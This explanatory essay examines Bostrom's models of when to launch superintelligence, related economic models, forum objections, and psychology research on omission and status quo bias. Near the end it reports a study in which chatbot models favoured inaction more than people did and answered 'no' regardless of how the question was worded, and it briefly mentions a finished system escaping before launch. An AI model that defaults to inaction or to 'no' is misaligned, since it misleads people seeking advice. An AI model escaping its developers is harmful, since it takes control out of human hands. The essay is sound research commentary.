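The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she is alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years she could then expect to live.

To find the best date, consider what she gains and loses by waiting a little longer when the risk stands at p. At a yearly rate, she gains the year itself. The risk also falls by rp, which is worth rp/m₁ years to her. But she has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost her the (1 − p)/m₁ years it offered. She should stop waiting when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

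1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk is above p*, waiting is better. If it is at or below p*, she should launch.

When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, p*, the risk at which she should launch, is about 18.6%. At a risk of 50%, waiting adds to her expected life at a rate of about 75 years per year of delay and subtracts from it at a rate of about 18, so she should wait. At 5%, it adds about 8 years and subtracts about 33, so she should already have launched. At 18.6%, both rates are about 28.

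The wait lasts until the risk falls to the threshold, which takes ln(p₀/p*) ÷ r. This is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about 9.4 years for one of 50%.

The famous 97% threshold is the special case in which research does not reduce the risk, so r is zero and the threshold is 1 − m₁/m₀. The threshold drops to 69% even if the risk falls by only 1% a year, and to 3.4% if the risk halves each year.

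The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. With an initial risk of 50%, launching immediately is best if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, because people would die during a delay that barely reduced the risk. The best wait is 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year, but only 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%, because faster research soon removes most of the risk.

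If Bostrom's model gives a three-year wait today, it would give a two-year wait next year, because a year's research would have lowered the risk. One of his readers worried that it would give three years again, leading to endless delay. Bostrom worries about a different kind of procrastination, in which whoever is in charge is never very old or very sick, and each new group finds its own reasons to wait.

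A more serious problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but only about 0.77% of people die in a year, because most are fairly young and decades from death. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. Putting 0.77% into the formula lowers the threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then roughly ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the death rate rising as today's population ages.

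### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launch if research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What counts | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
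| Years discounted at 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to extra years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At a modest rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life after a launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The years after a launch are then worth less than twice as much as the years people already expect, rather than 35 times as much. If research made no progress, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 44%.

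If life after the launch would also be better, a person loses more by waiting, but this effect has a limit. Even if that life would be infinitely good, so that she cared only about reaching it, she should still wait if the risk were above about 34%, because waiting would improve her chances. This assumes a 3% discount rate and 10% progress. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the good life to begin sooner. When life would be twice as good and the initial risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

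The last row is for people who value additional years less when they already have many. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this caution by raising the number of years, after the other adjustments, to the power 0.74, a figure he takes from research in health economics. A life twice as long is then only about 1.67 times as good, so the coin toss is a bad bet. This change makes the waits slightly longer.

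The risk can be very high even at the best launch date. With diminishing returns from research and an initial risk of 50%, launching after the optimal wait of 8.4 years would still carry a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. That date is best only because further research would reduce the risk too slowly to justify waiting longer.

### Priority to the worst off

Death rates vary widely from person to person. The 85-year-old in the earlier example had about five years left, so her yearly chance of dying is closer to 20% than 2.5%. By the same formula, with research removing a tenth of the risk each year, she should want to launch at any risk below about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch. He would lose almost no years of life by waiting another year, so he should let the research continue.

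Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose, and many of the sick will not live to see a later, safer launch. He also finds that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, despite being older, so the younger populations of poor countries are not a reason to expect the poor to prefer waiting.

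It is less clear whether the old count as worse off. An 85-year-old woman has little time left, but she has already lived longer than a child can be sure of living. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. If total lifespan is what matters, the two are equally badly off.

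On another view, a life is full at about 70 and further years add little. This would favour a much later launch, because the young could lose most of a full life while the old would have little to gain. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little at present because old people are so often ill, lonely or in pain, and that successful rejuvenation would change this. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but not that everyone would want another thousand years.

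### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence. Before that, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall".

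In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. If the system is available now, starts with a 50% risk and improves at 5% a year during the five-year stage, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the launch then has a 26% chance of killing everyone. If the risk instead starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

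Those two figures recur throughout Bostrom's results and are also the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. The model shows that people should use a windfall and stop when it runs out, but it provides no evidence that there will be one or that it will last 1.3 years.

If the windfall is real, hurrying at first can make sense even for someone who wants a pause. Suppose developers would normally need five years to build the system, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year during that time. The best plan in Bostrom's model is to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than without intervention. If the risk starts at 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for another three.

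Bostrom's slogan for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't think the models alone support any particular policy, since governments can't simply choose a date and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The strategy also depends on keeping the finished system safely until launch. In Bostrom's basic model, AI can kill people only at launch. He also considers that advanced systems might make the world more dangerous beforehand, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If this doubled the ordinary death rate, the pause for an 80% risk would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. The finished system might also escape before launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause temporarily removes the danger of training a stronger system, but the danger from the existing one continues.

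Finally, Bostrom considers developers who don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. The initial risk is one of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system's chance of failing equals the remaining risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing. Under one set of assumptions, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk rises slightly from 15.4% to 16.9%. Under another, it delays the average launch by a year and a half and cuts the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing helps in both cases, but only if developers are willing to act on a failure.

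### Models with other goals

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) concerns the survival of humanity rather than the lives of individuals. Waiting allows time for safety research but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety has slowed to the rate of this background danger.

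This gives nearly the same formula as before, but the yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, h, replaces the yearly chance that a person dies. The threshold is h ÷ (h + r). If each year other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity and research removes a tenth of the AI risk, the threshold is about 0.9%. If the AI risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. Almost all of the difference comes from counting human extinction instead of individual deaths.

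Concern for the survival of the species can also favour going faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that humanity may now be in its most dangerous period, advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could get humanity through this period sooner and raise its long-run chance of survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

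In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones instead asks how long a planner who wants to maximise total welfare should keep using AI that makes the economy grow faster but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. The planner should stop when a year of life has become worth ten times a year's consumption, because another year of AI is worthwhile only while people value a tenth of a year's consumption more than a hundredth of a year of life.

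How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the cumulative risk of extinction is about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls more steeply, so that welfare can never rise above a fixed limit, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. But if AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate much more risk, as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones. Longer life justifies far more risk than extra consumption does, because people still want to stay alive when they are rich.

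Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compared scenarios ranging from extinction to extreme abundance by the welfare of a representative person. They found that even a small chance of catastrophe justified large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases the person would prefer never to develop the technology. Jones's planner also becomes very cautious once additional wealth brings little benefit, so the two results are compatible.

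These models either need an estimate of how quickly research makes AI safer or leave safety progress out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, starts from the fact that nobody knows this rate. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, a limit meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. He doesn't look for the launch date that would produce the greatest welfare.

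In Gan's main example, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, research would halve the danger roughly every three months and reach the ceiling in about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows a delay of up to 12 more, for a total of 30. If research is less than 57% as productive as expected, the regulator can't both enforce the ceiling and keep the delay within 12 months. Even if research is more productive than that, the laboratory needs enough computing power left over to build the system.

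Gan proposes that the laboratory work only on safety at first and then follow its original development schedule. Because its computing power keeps growing, the delayed development needs a smaller share of its computers, and the rest can be used for more safety research. One version of the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even when research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose all the value they would have got from the AI in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. The 75% comes from the judgment of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the example shows how a delay could be useful but does not establish how dangerous AI is.

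### Objections and replies

Bostrom also posted his paper on the internet forum LessWrong and answered some of the criticisms there.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, objected most strongly to the exclusion of future people. He compared the paper's outlook to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid his own death, and thought that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to find out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would be horrified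 if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive at the time lived happily.

Habryka is right about that, and even a little concern for the future makes the best delay much longer. Another of Bostrom's readers reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of killing everyone fell from about 19% to 6%. Around the best date, a long delay reduces each person's life expectancy fairly little and makes human extinction much less likely.

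Critics also called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one thought that assuming a million or a billion years instead would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but said his fuller models would not give that result even for a billion years. The basic timing model doesn't give it either, since with 10% progress, a billion years of life would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The assumption matters much more if it is too optimistic. If superintelligence would give people 60 remaining years instead of 40, the threshold drops to about 6%, and someone who starts from a 20% risk should wait almost 11 years.

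Other critics said Bostrom had neglected safer ways to live longer, such as cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom accepted that progress in cryonics or in medicine for ageing would justify a longer wait. But very few people have signed up for cryonics, and he thinks progress against ageing has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress against ageing, and he sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

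Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. But as one critic pointed out, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. This omission matters because that likelihood could change the best launch time as much as the rate of safety progress, for which he tries many values.

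Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children, the survival of the world and, for some, a world they can understand. He thought the surgery analogy had replaced the patient's wishes with a planner's calculation. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He added that people care about their parents as well as their children, so concern for family is a reason to launch sooner as well as a reason to wait, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not written.

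Another commenter doubted that most people want very long lives, since societies devote so little effort to achieving them. Surveys could show whether people do. If extra years had no value and life after the launch were no better, the threshold in the basic model would be zero, and people would have no reason to launch while any risk remained.

Several critics questioned Bostrom's assumption that a successful launch would extend everyone's life. The rich might keep the treatments for themselves, or whoever controlled the AI might use it to dominate everyone else. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average remaining lifespan would stay at about 40 years, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. This also weakens his argument that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner, because the poor would face the same danger as the rich but might wait much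 longer for treatment.

The last objection concerns Bostrom's remark that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A critic asked whether we should then kill 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Almost anyone would find this monstrous, but in the simple model it is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom answered that actively killing people may be different from allowing technology to progress. He also noted that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves the winners and losers very unequal, which some people think is wrong in itself.

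The first reply works better for a government that permits AI development than for a company that launches the system, because the company itself would be killing people. The second is a reason to dislike the lottery, but it hardly justifies preferring that everyone die. As the critic pointed out, anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the lottery less bad than the launch, since the survivors could rebuild. The problem also arises at less extreme risks. At the 18.6% threshold, the equivalent lottery would kill about 1.5 billion people.

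## Experiments on action, inaction and the status quo

When Bostrom replied that killing people may be different from letting technology advance, he relied on a distinction that psychologists have studied since the 1980s. They found that people often prefer the option already in place, and often judge harm more leniently when it comes from doing nothing. The two tendencies are easy to confuse because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are.

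### Keeping what one has

The classic study of status quo bias is *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988). In one of its tasks, people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments, such as shares in a moderately risky company or government bonds. Some people inherited cash, while others inherited a portfolio already invested largely in one of the four. People were more likely to choose an investment if the great-uncle had already put most of the money there.

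Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial status quo bias in the health and retirement plans that university staff had chosen. These real choices matter because people answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical situation have little reason to think hard.

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed Californian households, some of which had a much more reliable electricity supply than others, and offered them six combinations of reliability and price. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that 60.2% of those with the reliable supply preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the poorer service at a 30% discount. Among those with the poorer service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% would pay 30% more for the reliable supply.

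It is unlikely that the two groups simply had opposite tastes that happened to match their existing service. But the researchers did not assign households to good or bad service at random. A family that has lived with power cuts for years may own torches and a camping stove, and so have less to gain from a better supply. Some of the preference for the status quo could therefore be a sensible response to money already spent.

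The laboratory result has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with two groups of Americans (311 and 316 people). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios.

### A vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease

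Ritov and Baron (1990) ran the best-known experiments on omission bias, reported in *Reluctance to vaccinate*. They asked 53 students at the University of Pennsylvania to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they thought the government should still make it compulsory.

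Anyone whose only aim was to reduce child deaths would accept up to 9 deaths from the vaccine per 10,000 children. Only 9% of the students set their limit that high. Another 57% chose a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths. Raising the price from $2 a child to $10 made almost no difference to the answers, so the students were not objecting to the cost.

Ritov and Baron then asked the students to suppose that the vaccine could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. Now 47% accepted the maximum of 9. The thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived had bothered many of them.

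In another experiment, 28 students made the decision both for a child of their own and for the whole state. Four misunderstood the task. The disease killed 10 in 10,000, and the other students would on average accept about 5.5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 for their own child and 5.8 under a compulsory law. They accepted about 7 when the deaths came from the disease because the vaccine had failed, although the child dies in both cases.

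The students also became more cautious about vaccinating when they learned that no one could tell which children were at risk from the vaccine. In one version of the problem, only 100 children in 10,000 were susceptible to its side effects, and no test could identify them. This information was no use to a parent, since the overall death rate stayed the same. Yet the average limit for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4, and it fell to 3.2 when the description mentioned a chemical in the body that made the vaccine dangerous. Learning that only some children were susceptible to the disease itself had no reliable effect.

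The most extreme answers came when Ritov and Baron let 40 people write down any number. If the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, respondents would vaccinate, on average, only if the disease killed more than 2,584. If the vaccine killed 1,000, the average rose to 10,693. A few very large answers can raise an average substantially, so these figures are better evidence that people demanded a wide margin than of its size.

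### Lying and keeping quiet

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) looked at how people judge someone who wants to cause harm. In its main story, a club tennis player called John will play Ivan, a much better player, in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing to Ivan. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. In both, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

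Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, a witness protects a local driver from blame for an accident, either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet. Here 68% thought keeping quiet was less bad. Only one person in either story rated an omission as worse. Among those who saw a difference, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

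Perhaps they thought that a man who speaks up wants the harm more than one who keeps quiet. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote another version in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of 36 people, 33 agreed that John's intentions were the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still thought it worse to recommend the dressing. So intention does not explain the whole effect, though the effect was smaller when the story made John's intentions clear.

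Most people who judged John's recommendation more harshly than his silence thought he played a larger part in causing the stomach ache when he spoke. One student wrote that a silent John "doesn't plant the seed" and just lets it grow.

Spranca and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate medical decisions. A patient had an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove this danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. People considered the choice as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official. They rated doing nothing above treatment in 13% of cases. When the risks were swapped, so that treatment was riskier, they preferred treatment in only 2% of cases. The bias towards inaction appeared even when people were choosing for themselves, but the great majority picked the safer option.

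### Change that happens unless someone objects

A parent who refuses a vaccine for a child is both doing nothing and preserving the status quo, so the experiments described so far don't show which of these the parent prefers. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two preferences by using hypothetical situations in which things would change unless someone acted.

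They started with investors who had each missed out on $1,200 by holding the wrong shares:

- Paul considered switching to better shares but kept what he had.
- George switched out of the better shares.
- Frank's manager offered to switch him out of the better shares, and he did not object.
- Henry's manager offered to switch him into the better shares, and he objected.

Frank's holdings changed although he did nothing, while Henry acted to keep his as they were. Frank should feel worse than Henry if people mainly dislike change, and Henry should feel worse if they mainly dislike having acted. Twenty students ranked the four investors by how bad they would feel, and did the same for people in similar stories about a plane crash, a college course, a lost job and a missed flight. Fourteen usually thought the person in Henry's position would feel worse, and four usually thought the opposite.

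Ritov and Baron next asked 50 people to choose between pairs of student loans, library rules, bank accounts, restaurant vouchers and insurance policies. Each choice came in nine versions. In some versions of the insurance choice, a person would keep her present policy unless she asked to change it, while in others the insurer would replace it unless she objected. The versions let Ritov and Baron vary which option required action without changing which one was the status quo, and vice versa.

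In about three-quarters of the comparisons, people chose the same option both times. Of the changes that depended on which option required action, 72% favoured inaction. Of those that depended on which option was the status quo, 51% favoured the status quo, which is no better than chance. People also preferred inaction when neither option was the status quo, so they were not merely accepting an earlier recommendation.

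Some preference for the status quo remained when both options required action, with 62% of the changes favouring it. Ritov and Baron concluded only that a reluctance to act accounts for at least part of what others had called status quo bias.

### If a pause is the act

For a legislature, AI development resembles the version in which the insurer is about to replace the policy, because development will continue unless the legislature acts to pause it. In the choices Ritov and Baron studied, people's reluctance to act was stronger than their attachment to the status quo. The reluctance would count against a pause, and the attachment would count in favour of one.

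The closest parallel to the AI case is a further experiment, in which 25 people first said which of two options they preferred and later learned that their current option would change unless they objected. They let the change happen 27% of the time when it went against their stated preference, and objected 10% of the time when it matched that preference. If people think about AI in the same way, some who would prefer slower progress will not support a pause, because somebody would have to impose it. Generalizing from restaurant vouchers to the future of humanity is a large step, though, and people may well overcome a slight reluctance to act when they think their lives are in danger.

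Anticipated regret could push in the same direction. A minister who blocks AI and later learns that it would have cured cancer is in Henry's position, while one who lets development continue and sees it end in disaster is in Frank's. But fear of regret is a particularly poor guide to existential risk, because nobody would survive an extinction to regret it.

Given the finding about missing information, people who see launching as the act may dwell on how little anyone knows about superintelligence, while people who see pausing as the act may dwell on how rival countries would respond. Each group may overlook how much is unknown about the alternative, so both should ask what could go wrong under either policy.

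Company executives may also be reluctant to act. If a training run is under way and the release date is fixed, cancelling may feel more like acting than continuing does.

People sometimes prefer action to inaction. Ritov and Baron report that people favour acting when the decision-maker is responsible for those affected, and voters hold governments responsible for public safety. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), people thought it better to change a factory's production process than to leave it alone, as long as the manager did not know how the change would turn out. A minister who has promised to protect the public might be blamed more for failing to act than for acting.

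Ritov and Baron suggest reducing these biases by requiring a decision either way. A parliament could, for instance, set a date on which it must vote either to permit the next stage of AI development or to forbid it, so that neither happens by default. They think laws that lapse unless someone renews them may go too far against the status quo. A pause with an expiry date would have this effect, because it would end unless someone acted to extend it. That would reassure people who fear a temporary pause will become permanent, but worry those who expect the danger to outlast it.

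### Criticism and replication

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), questioned whether the vaccine studies had found either an omission or a bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarized the main criticisms from Connolly, Reb and others. Vaccination is a complicated moral and social question, and some people hold fixed beliefs about it, such as that no risk of killing a child is acceptable, so it may reveal little about action and inaction in general. The studies also asked people to balance probabilities instead of simply asking whether they would vaccinate. And many of them showed the same person both the harmful act and the harmful omission, which may have prompted people to look for a difference.

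The complaint about balancing probabilities is strong. If the disease kills 10 children in 10,000 and the scale runs from 0 to 10, people who answer at random will accept 5 deaths on average and look biased against the vaccine. The actual average was about 5.5. In the brain-damage study, where people rated two treatments side by side, only 13% of the ratings favoured the more dangerous omission, whereas 80% of students set too low a limit for the vaccine. But random answers can't explain why so many people became more willing to vaccinate when the vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway, so the method probably exaggerated a real bias.

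Real parents who refuse vaccines may also have other reasons. Jamison and colleagues mention a survey that extended the laboratory findings to actual decisions about the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. These 43 were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. A parent who believes this is mistaken, but she is choosing what she thinks is the safer option.

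To deal with some of the objections, Jamison and colleagues repeated the stories about the tennis player and the witness with 313 Americans. Each person read only one ending of each story and answered questions to check their understanding. People still judged the harmful act more harshly than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness. With a difference of that size, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the act would give the harsher rating about 62% of the time.

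The replication also made the original interpretation less certain. Participants thought that John and the witness intended the harm more when they acted than when they kept quiet. Intention can matter morally, so some of the harsher judgement may have been reasonable. Participants also thought that the characters would regret keeping quiet slightly more than acting. This is the opposite of the pattern in the stories about shares, so we can't assume that people always expect to regret actions more. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win.

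The broadest evidence comes from *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), which combined 49 results from 21 samples. On average, people judged acts more harshly than omissions by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). At the bottom of that range, someone judging an act would be harsher than someone judging an omission only 54% of the time, and at the top about 71%. Some of the paper's checks suggested that journals had been more likely to publish positive results, which would make the average too high.

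Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a preliminary analysis of the same number of samples, had put the difference at 0.80. The fall to 0.45 shows how much the estimate depends on how the studies are combined. Yeung, Yay and Feldman suggested in a poster that the effect may be weaker when each person sees only one version of a story, when the decision-maker is highly responsible for the person at risk, and when there is no clear bad outcome.

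The published analysis also found that the effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. This limits what we can infer from it about a pause. People might blame a government more for causing deaths through a pause than for failing to prevent deaths, and still vote for the policy they thought would save more lives.

### Omission bias in language models

People now ask chatbots for moral advice, and the answers may be biased. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

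A second study, with 474 people, found that, unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might advise against an action when asked whether to take it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. Both biases appeared again in a study that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, with 491 people for comparison.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced the biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, because they did not find the same pattern in a version of Llama without that training. A company could therefore have introduced the biases by accident while trying to make its chatbot helpful and harmless.

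If the tendency to say "no" extended to policy, a chatbot might say no both when a voter asks whether the government should stop AI development and when she asks whether the government should let it continue. She could protect herself by asking both questions. The experiments did not test whether the tendency extends to policy, and companies have since replaced all four models, so the results don't measure the advice people get today.

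### From what people think to what is right

None of these experiments can show that people are mistaken to treat acts and omissions differently, as Spranca and colleagues acknowledge. They call the difference a bias because they assume, based on philosophical arguments, that acts and omissions are morally equivalent when intentions, knowledge and results are the same. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all their data and still say that 65% of the students were right about John.

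Jonathan Baron, who worked on most of these studies, defends the assumption with an example. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and the victims will be chosen at random from the same population. Each person is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so each would want you to act. If you refuse, you go against everyone's wishes so that you can avoid killing anyone yourself. Baron and Ritov add that if you refuse because you would feel worse about having killed, you are putting your feelings above other people's lives.

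Spranca and colleagues also try to explain why so many people would get this wrong. Harmful acts usually do involve worse intentions than harmful omissions, and often more effort and more knowledge of the consequences, so judging acts more harshly is a good rule of thumb. People then apply the rule even where those reasons are absent, like a pupil who learns to multiply base by height for a parallelogram and does the same with a trapezium. Spranca and colleagues also think the rule is convenient, because people who hold themselves responsible only for the harm they do can ignore the suffering they could relieve.

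Baron thinks philosophers who defend the distinction argue in a circle. They describe a case, report that killing seems worse than letting die, and treat this intuition as evidence, although the dispute is about whether such intuitions are reliable.

Defenders can say the same about Baron. His argument about the five and the ten relies on the principle that it is right to do whatever improves everyone's chances, and the self-driving ambulance case was meant to show that this is sometimes false. If he rejects that intuition because a philosopher had it, he needs some other support for his own principle. Quinn and Woollard also derive the distinction from each person's authority over his own body and belongings, rather than relying only on reactions to cases. A survey of students can't refute that argument, though it may fail for other reasons.

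A psychological explanation of a belief also does not show that the belief is false. Psychologists could explain how a child comes to believe that seven and five make twelve, and the sum would still be correct. An explanation undermines a moral judgement only if it shows that people would make the judgement whether or not it was true. The appeal to convenience partly meets this condition for people who excuse themselves from giving to charity. It is a weaker explanation of why a parent would leave her own child in greater danger, although Spranca and colleagues suggest that she may be trying to avoid blaming herself.

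The tennis story is also a poor test of the philosophers' view. John has no justification for harming Ivan, whether he speaks or keeps quiet, so Quinn's reply to Rachels applies here too. A defender of the distinction could agree with the students who thought both versions of John equally immoral.

The experiments are more damaging where no one's rights are at stake. If a woman accepts an insurance policy when it is the default but not when she has to ask for it, nothing in Quinn or Woollard justifies the difference. The effort of asking is too small to matter, and she is the only person affected. The same is true of a patient who accepts a 20% chance of brain damage to avoid a treatment that carries a 15% chance of it. He is more likely to be harmed without the treatment, though he may call refusing it letting nature take its course.

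A parent deciding whether to vaccinate her child is in nearly the same position. The child bears the vaccine's risk and also gets its benefit, so a defender of the distinction can agree with Baron that the parent should choose whichever option is safer. Compulsory vaccination is a harder case, because the state would force some children to take a vaccine that killed them. Several students raised this objection, which is similar to the one people make to AI companies imposing risks.

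Many students accepted the vaccine once Ritov and Baron changed its victims to children who would have died anyway. This change is especially relevant to AI because a failed superintelligence would kill everyone, including the more than 99% of people who would otherwise have survived the year. Someone who objects to a launch for that reason might share the students' reluctance, but she has also noticed a real difference between the people a launch would kill and the people who would have died without it.

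## Surveys and experiments on catastrophe, routine deaths and AI

Economists use the term catastrophe aversion for the attitude that deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number spread over time. People with this attitude have a reason to fear AI beyond the number of deaths they expect from it, because a failed superintelligence would kill everybody together, while the people who die each day die separately.

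### Deaths together and deaths apart

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread of possible tolls. Their example is the American president and vice-president flying to a ceremony. If they share a plane, either both survive the flight or both die. If they take separate planes, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the country is much less likely to lose both leaders, so a catastrophe-averse person would separate them.

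Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. People preferred the more catastrophic risk in 13 and the less catastrophic one in three. The other three were mixed, including Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, in which the answers depended on whether the outcomes were described as deaths or lives saved.

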